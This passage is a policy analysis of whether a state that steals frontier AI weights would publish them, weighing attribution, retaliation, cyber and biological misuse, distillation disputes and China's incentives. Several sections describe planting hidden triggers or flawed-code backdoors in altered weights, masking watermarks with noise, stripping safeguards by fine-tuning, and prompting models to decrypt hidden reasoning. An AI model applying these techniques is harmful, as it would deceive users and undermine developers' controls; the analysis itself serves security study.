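The route into the developer's network may be worth more than any one model. Suppose that it has the same chance, p, of staying open each time until the next model is ready. A thief that keeps quiet can then expect to steal

p / (1 − p)

more models through it. This is one more model if p is 50%, and four if p is 80%. Banerjee notes that developers would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might have only "one chance", although he wouldn't be surprised if it had many. Publication would also alarm the other frontier developers, and the thief might lose its access to them too.

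Publishing a model's weights would show the developer that they had been stolen, which it might not otherwise know. After someone found a recording device in an OpenAI meeting room, the company said it had no indication so far that the employee involved had illegally accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, a summary of a Vox report.

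The inequality given earlier leaves out these losses, so it needs another term, S, for what the thief loses because the victim learns of the theft. The state should publish if

w × L + D > E + S + H + C

S is close to zero if the victim has already discovered the theft and closed the route.

### Whose model is it, and who released it?

Banerjee doubts that a state would publish because being found out would harm its diplomatic relations. He expects the developer to recognise its model, for example by a hidden response to a secret phrase. This supports his argument less than he suggests, because the phrase would prove whose model it is, while that harm depends on proving which state released it.

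The developer can probably confirm within hours that the published weights are its own. It can compare the numbers with its original copy or, if the thief has altered them, test whether the model still gives a hidden response to a secret phrase. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found that such a response could survive later safety training. But every copy of the model would respond the same way, so the test can't show who published it.

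A developer could make different tiny, harmless changes to each copy of the weights it stores, so that a published file might show which server it came from and so how the thief got in. The thief could hide these marks by adding small random changes. Even if the marks survived, investigators would have to connect the break-in to a government, using evidence such as the hackers' servers, payments and mistakes, or a spy inside the agency responsible.

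Proving who stole the weights would not necessarily prove who released them. Two states might have broken into the same developer, just as two Russian agencies both broke into the DNC. An ally might have leaked a copy given to it in confidence, or a disgruntled officer might have posted the file without orders. After the NSA leak, it was soon clear that the tools were the NSA's, but not who had released them.

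Banerjee's argument therefore applies more strongly to a state that offers the stolen model as an online service under its own name than to one that posts the file anonymously. It still has some force against anonymous posting, because few states could break into a frontier developer and all of them would be suspects. A government can also impose sanctions based on evidence that would not convince a court.

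### When states reveal secret weapons

The political scientists Green and Long (2020) study a similar choice in military competition. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, they ask when a state should let an adversary know about a capability that depends on secrecy. The state has to reveal the capability to deter anyone with it, but the adversary may then fix the weakness that the capability exploits, which would stop it from working.

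They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they have other ways to do the same thing and if the adversary would struggle to respond. Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives an example at each extreme. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt the Soviet Union's control of its forces, including its nuclear weapons. The programme was unique and the Soviets could have countered it fairly easily, so the Americans kept it secret. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The Americans had plenty of other ways to listen, and Soviet air defence was likely to resist changing its procedures.

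Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast, Long explains that in the 1960s this tracking gave the United States a unique warning of Soviet plans for a major war, and that the United States expected the Soviets to fix the weakness easily if they found out about it. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, told them. They built longer-range missiles and moved the submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of their ability to find the submarines, and admirals now discussed it openly in Congress. They believed the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines even if they knew why they needed them.

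Stolen weights only partly fit this theory. Green and Long point out that a new tank still works if the enemy hears about it. The same is true of a stolen model, but the thief's route into the developer's network and any flaws or tricks the thief has found with the model depend on secrecy.

Under their uniqueness condition, a close second in AI would seem more likely to publish than a state with no frontier developer, because the close second has its own model only a few months behind the stolen one, while the other state has nothing else like it. The inequality instead favours publication by the state with few chips. It is probably the better guide here, because a capability can be unique without being worth much to a state that can't run it at scale. The theory does help with timing, since a stolen model becomes less unique to either state as soon as that state gets another one as good.

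Within days, the victim could close the route used to steal the weights, which is a reason to conceal the theft. But the victim could do almost nothing about the weights once they were published, and this favors publishing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* notes that a response might require coordination among everyone who has a copy. By Green and Long's reasoning, a state should be most willing to publish once it no longer has a route to protect.

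In a major war, Long expects states to use their secret capabilities rather than reveal them. In a crisis, he sees limited value in revealing them, because an adversary might back down, fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. He thinks revealing them works best in long peacetime competition, where a state can make its political gains last. Publishing weights is irreversible, but it affects the victim's lead only until the victim has a better model, so a state that published in peacetime would make few lasting gains.

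A state might be more tempted to publish in a crisis than Long's argument implies. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* finds that states may reveal a secret capability in a crisis instead of taking direct military action. A state could likewise publish weights to hurt its rival without attacking it. But publishing would be a poor bargaining move, because the state could not take the weights back in return for concessions.

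Green and Long also write about states that want the adversary to know how strong they are. A state that publishes under a false name gets no credit for its strength. If it wants credit, it can prove privately that it has the weights, for instance by sending the victim a single layer. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes a similar point about weapons, which is that a state can reveal part of a capability by showing what a missile can do while hiding how it works.

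A private warning might do some of the damage the state wants. According to War on the Rocks, an American site on military affairs, the United States got the Soviet Union to waste resources late in the Cold War partly by revealing its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft. A developer that learned of a theft might stop training while it rebuilt its security. Anthropic did this for more than a month as a precaution. The state could thus delay its rival without giving the model to anyone else.

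### Using the weights first and publishing later

A state might try to get the best of both by using the weights secretly and publishing them when they are nearly obsolete. The difficulty is that its exclusivity and the victim's lead over third parties run out on the same day, when third parties get an equally good model some other way. Suppose that day is r months off. If publication would cost the victim v points a month until then, and exclusivity is worth u points a month to the thief, publishing gains the thief

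w × v × r

and costs it

u × r

in lost exclusivity. Both amounts shrink at the same rate. If exclusivity is worth more than the damage to the rival in the first month, it is still worth more in the last week, when neither is worth much.

Waiting can help if the model loses its private value faster than this, for example because the thief has finished the research it wanted to do or trained a better model of its own. A state that mainly wants disorder can also wait without losing much. But S doesn't shrink as the model ages. If the thief still has access to the developer's network, publishing last year's model could stop it from stealing next year's.

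Early discovery changes the decision more. The table shows the state with few chips again, using the same invented numbers and a new secrecy loss of 6 points. It assumes that third parties would catch up eight months after the theft, and that the victim's loss and the thief's exclusivity shrink evenly until then. For simplicity, the other terms stay constant.

| Term | Month 1, undiscovered | Month 1, discovered | Month 7, discovered |
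|---|---|---|---|
| w × L, weighted loss to victim | 17.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| D, disorder | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Gain from publishing** | **22.5** | **22.5** | **7.5** |
| E, exclusivity lost | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| S, secrecy lost | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| H, harm from third parties | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C, exposure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Cost of publishing** | **28.4** | **22.4** | **18.6** |

While the theft is secret, the state should keep the weights. If the victim discovers the theft after a month, publishing becomes almost exactly as good as keeping them. If discovery comes after seven months, publishing is too late because the rival has little lead left to lose. A state that is a close second should keep the weights in all three cases. Even after early discovery, it would lose about 62 points by publishing, for the same gain of 22.5.

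Given the near-tie in the middle column, the decision would depend on how much exposure would harm the state, and discovery of the theft could increase or reduce that harm. If the victim's government has already punished the state for the theft, it may have little left to threaten. If it has only named the state, everyone will assume that the state also released the weights, and a front persona will protect the state less. Discovery would also put the state under time pressure, because the victim might release its next model sooner once it knew that someone could publish the current one.

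### How might governments retaliate?

No government appears to have said publicly what it would do to a state that published stolen weights. The nearest precedent is the American response to distillation. In a warning described by eSecurity Planet, American security agencies publicly named the companies they accused, and the House of Representatives has considered penalties for such copying. Distillation by private firms is a milder offence than a state stealing and releasing a whole model, so the response to it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat such a state.

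American law provides some penalties. People who steal trade secrets for a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Another law, in force since January 2023, requires the president to impose sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The president can waive these sanctions, but could also threaten to use them against foreign companies that built products on the published model, which might reduce the damage to the developer. Diplomatic agreements are weaker. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal intellectual property through hacking to give their companies a competitive advantage. A state that gave a stolen model to everyone could argue that it had not broken such a promise.

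Retaliation could not make published weights secret again. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, but it calls publicly available weights "irreversibly proliferated". Sabotaging the thief's data centres might stop it from using a secret copy, but would not affect copies that others had downloaded. For this reason, *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends acting before the theft, through better security, diplomacy with the suspected attacker or disruption of its hacking operations. A government that wanted to deter publication would also have to make its threat in advance. It could, for example, threaten to cut off a state's access to advanced chips, which would deter a state that was building large data centres more than one that had few.

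Publication would probably provoke a stronger response than secret theft. Governments tend to tolerate spying because they do it themselves. After hackers stole the records of about 22 million people from the American government's personnel office, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." The United States did not publicly sanction China over the theft. A published model could harm people in many countries, and their governments might join in punishing whoever released it. Other governments might welcome a free frontier model and choose not to investigate where it came from.

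The American and French reactions to Russia's leaks suggest that deniability would delay this response more than prevent it. American officials would need to persuade allies before they could impose broad sanctions, and might not want to reveal how they identified the publisher. If the delay lasted several months, publication would already have done most of its damage to the developer's lead.

A state that published stolen weights would get less protection from the victim's embarrassment than one that kept the theft secret. A developer that suspected a secret theft might say little to avoid alarming customers and investors, and its government might also prefer to keep the matter private. Once the weights were public, neither could keep the theft quiet. The developer would then have good reason to blame a foreign state, since losing a model to a skilled spy service looks better than losing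 it to a careless employee. Politicians could still turn on the company for failing to protect its weights. Their attacks might weaken the pressure to retaliate, and would satisfy a state that mainly wanted to humiliate the developer.

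## How much disorder could published weights cause, and for whom?

A state might publish stolen weights to cause trouble, even if it cared little about the developer's lead. Criminals could use the model in attacks, and researchers and journalists could search it for something embarrassing. The state could also alter the weights before releasing them. But many capable models are already free to download, so the release would add only the trouble that people couldn't already cause with those models.

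### Losing the developer's controls

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse and stop it. According to CBS News, Anthropic found the accounts it banned over possible bioweapons work partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. It also used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and tests whether people can prompt its models into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

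Once the weights are public, the developer loses this control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026) think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer can at most make this laborious. Hugging Face already lists more than 8,000 models under the usual name for versions that don't refuse requests. Volunteers would probably make such a version of a stolen frontier model soon after its release, if the thief hadn't already done so.

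### What hackers could do with a frontier model

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by letting them attack simulated company networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on such a network, succeeding in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

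AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, which it expected to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier network, it had strong security controls and no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in on all 23 of their completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

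The test was easier than attacking a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was watching the network for intruders, the software lacked recent patches and an important Windows protection was off. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

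AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so its results overstate what a criminal could do with OpenAI's public service. They are a better guide to what he could do with published weights. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI on the barriers real attackers face: the developer's safeguards and monitoring, the need to get into the network, and any security team that might notice them. Publishing the weights would remove only the developer's safeguards and monitoring.

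### Compared with what is already free

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a similar gap using a newer model, GLM-5.3. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost AISI an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, so a criminal might choose the open-weight model for any job it could do.

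The gap may have widened since those measurements. AISI warned that they don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that began in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects the ability that beat Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If he is right, a thief who published GPT-6.2 Astra in early December 2026 would give criminals this ability one month to about a year early.

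Even a few months could matter, because defenders need the time to prepare. Suppose an organisation halves its exposure to AI-assisted attacks every h months. If attackers get the model m months early, the total damage they do to this organisation is

2^(m/h)

times what it would otherwise have been. The table shows this for a release six months early. The numbers are invented, and one unit is the damage that attackers could do in a month at today's level of exposure.

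| Organisation | Exposure halves every | Damage without publication | Damage with publication | Added damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 months | 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Slow | 12 months | 12.2 | 17.3 | 5.1 |

Publication quadruples the damage to the fast organisation, which would otherwise have fixed most of its problems within six months. It adds more total damage to the slow one, which would have suffered badly even without publication. Both would probably fix their problems faster once they heard about the release, so the actual increase would be smaller.

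### Biological weapons

Help with a biological weapon could do much more harm than help with hacking, but the evidence that models can provide it is weaker. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people planned how to acquire such a weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The trial tested planning, so it doesn't show that participants could have carried out their plans. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help.

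*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

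So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial ended in August 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public. The result is decent evidence that publishing a mid-2025 model would have helped beginners only a little. It doesn't show much about the effect of publishing a model stolen today, or about trained biologists, who need less help with laboratory technique.

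Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with open-weight models already released by others. Wallace and colleagues concluded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available. They also found that gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, so a stolen frontier model could add more.

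### Scandal and alarm

Publishing a model's weights can embarrass its developer. Anyone with the weights can calculate how likely the model is to produce a given passage, which makes it easier to find out what the developer trained it on. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 models and found that the largest version of Llama 3.1 they tested had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. Authors suing a frontier developer would want to run the same test on its stolen model. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

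Outsiders might also discover strange behaviour. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training and did not claim that DeepSeek had intended it. A hostile state could exploit a similar discovery in an American model, whatever the cause. But the state can't know in advance that people will find anything, and it could look for such behaviour itself before deciding to publish.

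Publication could cause alarm even if criminals made little use of the model. After every serious hack in the following months, people would ask whether the stolen weights had helped. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that investigators struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model. When Hugging Face disclosed its July 2026 break-in, it didn't know which model the attacker had used, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible only later. A developer whose weights were stolen could therefore find it hard to refute false rumours about what its model had done.

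### Altered copies

Leakers sometimes doctor stolen documents. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied one case in *Tainted Leaks* (2017). In October 2016 hackers stole emails from David Satter, an American journalist who had criticised the Kremlin. A pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut then published an altered version of one of his documents. The original described a project by Radio Liberty, a US government-funded broadcaster. The changes made the project look like a much larger scheme to pay Russian journalists and activists for articles criticising the Russian government. Citizen Lab could identify each change because it had the original.

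A state could alter a model before publishing it. For example, it could train the model to write subtly flawed code when a request mentions a certain company, or to say something outrageous that the state could then blame on the developer. The developer could tell that someone had changed the weights, but perhaps not what the changes did. Everyone else would have only the altered copy, with no original to compare it to.

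Nobody has a reliable general test for hidden changes. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could show, with very few errors, when it was about to misbehave, but they had planted the misbehaviour themselves and knew roughly what to look for. In February 2026 Microsoft presented a scanner that searches open-weight models for secret trigger phrases without knowing them in advance. Microsoft had tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Detection may also have a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden changes are impossible to detect in practice. Their strongest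 result covers much simpler models than those behind chatbots.

The developer could publish a hash, a short code computed from the original file that changes if anyone alters even one number. People could then detect a doctored copy without the developer revealing the weights. But if the copy were genuine, the hash would reassure the people the developer wanted to discourage from using it. The developer might prefer to say nothing and let them worry, much as Macron's campaign benefited from uncertainty about which leaked files were real.

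Altering the weights before publishing them suits a state that wants to cause disorder better than one that wants to take the developer's customers, because careful companies would worry more than criminals that the weights contained a backdoor.

### Help for defenders

Defenders could use a published model too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI let the company's investigators analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder in hours, rather than the usual days. Running GLM-5.2 on their own computers also kept the passwords and other secrets in the logs from leaving the company. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advised defenders to choose a model before an emergency that they could run themselves.

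In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing partly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

The case for defensive use is weaker for a stolen model than for one its developer chose to release. A hospital's lawyers might forbid it to use stolen weights, and its security team would have to consider whether the thief had altered them. GLM-5.2, a free model, was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, so many defenders wouldn't need a stolen one. A stolen frontier model would help defenders most where it could find flaws that free models miss, but fixing those flaws can still take a hospital or a factory months.

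### Which countries would suffer most?

A state that publishes the weights can't choose who downloads them or whom those people attack. It can only estimate whether its rival would suffer more than it would.

Rich countries have the most to lose from hacking, since they run more of daily life online and have more companies that can afford a ransom. According to several security companies, roughly half of the victims that ransomware gangs name on their websites are American. But rich countries also have the most skilled defenders and the earliest access to new models. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says about 150 organisations have access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, and argues that most developing countries have no way to join them. A hospital in Nairobi would have to defend itself with whatever tools were publicly available. NCSC forecasts a similar divide between computer systems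 that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that don't, and many of the weaker systems will be in rich countries too.

Russia has some protection from its own criminals. Russian police mostly ignore ransomware gangs that attack only foreigners, and many of the gangs' programs shut down if they detect a Russian keyboard setting. But Russia's enemies still attack it. In July 2025 pro-Ukrainian hackers claimed an attack that made the airline Aeroflot cancel dozens of flights. Iran has similar enemies. In June 2025 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency at an Iranian exchange. A published frontier model would be useful to both groups. China, with its huge digital economy, has more to protect than North Korea, which has few networks that outsiders could attack.

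Biological harm would be even harder to confine. A contagious disease could reach the country that published the model, and a poor health system there would make the harm worse. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 and reported no Covid outbreak until May 2022, but few countries could isolate themselves for that long.

The publisher would have the advantage of knowing the release date. It could spend the preceding months using the model to find and fix security flaws in its own ministries, banks and power stations. Protecting thousands of private companies would be harder, because telling that many people would risk exposing the plan.

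Some governments might accept the remaining risk. The GRU released NotPetya even though it could spread back into Russia, which it did. But NotPetya did most of its damage in a few days, while a published model would stay available for years, including to opponents, at home and in exile, of the government that published it. Assuming that a rival would always suffer more would also be risky, because the balance could shift as each country improved its defences.

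A state that wanted disorder without the risk of an epidemic would prefer a model good at hacking but useless for biology. Frontier models are usually good at both. The state could try to remove the biological knowledge before publishing, but Casper and colleagues note that removing what a model has already learned is difficult, and someone else could train it back in.

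## Which states would have reason to publish?

Most frontier developers are American, so the most likely thieves are the United States' rivals. These rivals differ most in how well they could use a stolen model themselves. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, found that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, leaving about 12% for all other countries combined.

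The table compares possible thieves. The columns on gains and retaliation are inferences.

| Thief | AI computing capacity | Gain from ending the American lead over third parties | Exposure to retaliation | Record of publishing stolen material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 14% of the world's | Mixed, because its own AI companies would suffer too | High, though it can hit back | Little known |
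| Russia | Small | Political more than commercial | Reduced by existing sanctions, but it depends on China | Long, but mainly documents |
| North Korea | Very small | Slight | Little left to sanction | Sony's emails and films |
| Iran | Very small | Slight, though it might want disorder | Military as well as economic | Several leaks |
| American allies | Part of the remaining 12% | Negative for those with AI companies | Very high | None known |

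### China already gives models away

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* calls it the largest open language model in history. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that at launch K3 ranked third among all models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first on a test of building web pages. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

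Some people see such releases as a strategy for weakening American companies. Yoon, in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, argued in 2025 that nobody would pay for a closed model if an equally good one were free, so openness could be a powerful weapon for Beijing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Xi Jinping has endorsed open source without conditions. On the day Moonshot announced K3, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an organisation that will promote Chinese AI abroad.

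The companies have a simpler explanation for publishing their models. Zixuan Li, a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, said in November 2025 that his company had to be open "for people to use our models". A shortage of chips is another reason. A few days after launching K3, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new users. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little by letting others run its model on their own chips.

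The companies' own explanation for releasing their models seems the more convincing one. Alibaba kept its best model closed in spring 2026 while DeepSeek and Moonshot went on releasing theirs, and Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes this to company strategy rather than government influence. Beijing probably would not have let Alibaba keep its model closed if it had been directing a campaign to undercut American prices. But Beijing could have stopped the other companies' releases and didn't, and those releases put pressure on American prices whatever the motive.

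### Has Beijing restricted open releases?

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights, but no ban was in force in early December. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the rules would cover a model if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it had at least two trillion weights, or if it ranked among the world's ten best. K3 is large enough to qualify. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

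China's draft export controls contain a big exception for technology that is already public, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), and the government might automatically authorise some new open releases. For now, companies only have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and it is unclear whether this applies to posting weights online. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not yet doing so.

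Companies have already become more cautious. In November, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their latest models' ability to help with cyberattacks. The government's draft export ban would also cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

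This is fairly strong evidence about how Beijing would view publishing stolen weights. A government that worries about what foreigners might do with its own companies' models has even more reason to worry about a stronger American model with its safeguards removed.

### Accusations of distillation

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers improved their models by distilling American ones. Distillation does not involve stealing weights, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that it gets around the defences companies have built against weight theft.

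In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that details of other accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

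In April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The day before, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee had approved a bill to list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible.

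In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI.

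OpenAI made its own accusation at the end of that month. It had found a campaign, starting on 1 July, to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports about 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI eventually found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users and had blocked the campaign by 28 July. One trick, according to Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema*, was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask the model to decrypt it in another. OpenAI said nobody had broken into its systems. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) notes that OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but could not say whether the rest belonged to the same operation.

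Moonshot had not publicly answered OpenAI when the first reports appeared. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gave the fullest reply to the American accusations. It said that they had no factual basis, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones for the charge to make sense. American companies do distil each other's models. Elon Musk has admitted under oath that xAI used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

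Some distillation almost certainly took place, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much it helped. One researcher estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares them with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training R1, but DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. If the exchanges were all of similar length, DeepSeek got between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, less than that stage used.

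Several official claims also have timing problems. The security agencies say DeepSeek copied other models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of the models they list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period. These two can't have contributed to the original R1, although DeepSeek may have used them for a later version of V3. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports doubts that K3 was distilled from Fable, since by the article's dates Fable came out only 15 days before K3. The campaign OpenAI discovered peaked eight days after K3's announcement, so it was more likely to help a later model.

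Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers about its identity. This suggests that Claude's output was in the training data, though that output could have come from ordinary web pages. Even Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, said that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance.

### What would publication add for China?

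Free Chinese models already do much of what China could hope to achieve by publishing an American one. Customers can use them to bargain for lower prices or stop paying American developers altogether. These models are perhaps four to seven months behind newly released American models and further behind unreleased ones, so publishing stolen weights would only close that remaining gap.

China would risk a trade conflict with the United States for those months. Washington is already considering sanctions over distillation alone, and it could reverse its January 2026 decision to make it easier for Chinese companies to apply for some advanced American chips, including Nvidia's H200. The United States would have something to lose too, because China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, as Just Security warns. But publishing would also mean giving away a model that Chinese companies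 could have used in secret.

Publishing an American frontier model would also hurt Moonshot and Z.ai. Many customers choose K3 or GLM because no better model is free to download, and the two companies would lose part of that advantage, at least among people willing to use a stolen model. They could study the American model, but Beijing could let them do that without publishing it.

If new Chinese restrictions ended open releases of the country's models, another state, such as Russia, might be more tempted to publish stolen American weights. Third parties would otherwise have to wait longer for a free substitute, so publishing each stolen model would erase more of the American lead.

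### Releasing a model trained with stolen weights

China also has an option that seems better than publishing the stolen weights. A Chinese company could use them to train a model and release it under its own name. The company would get the users and the credit, and the American developer might never learn of the theft, so the thief could keep its access to the developer's network.

The stolen model would be a better teacher than one reached through fraudulent accounts, and the developer would see no suspicious requests. The company could train the student on the teacher's internal activity as well as its answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this as a common technique for companies with permission to distil a model. The stolen model could then write practice problems for the student and grade its solutions.

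The theft would be easy to deny because the student model would have different weights and perhaps a different architecture. If people noticed a resemblance, the company could blame text collected from the internet. At worst it could admit to ordinary distillation, which its competitors also do. The United States could then only make an accusation much like those China has already rejected.

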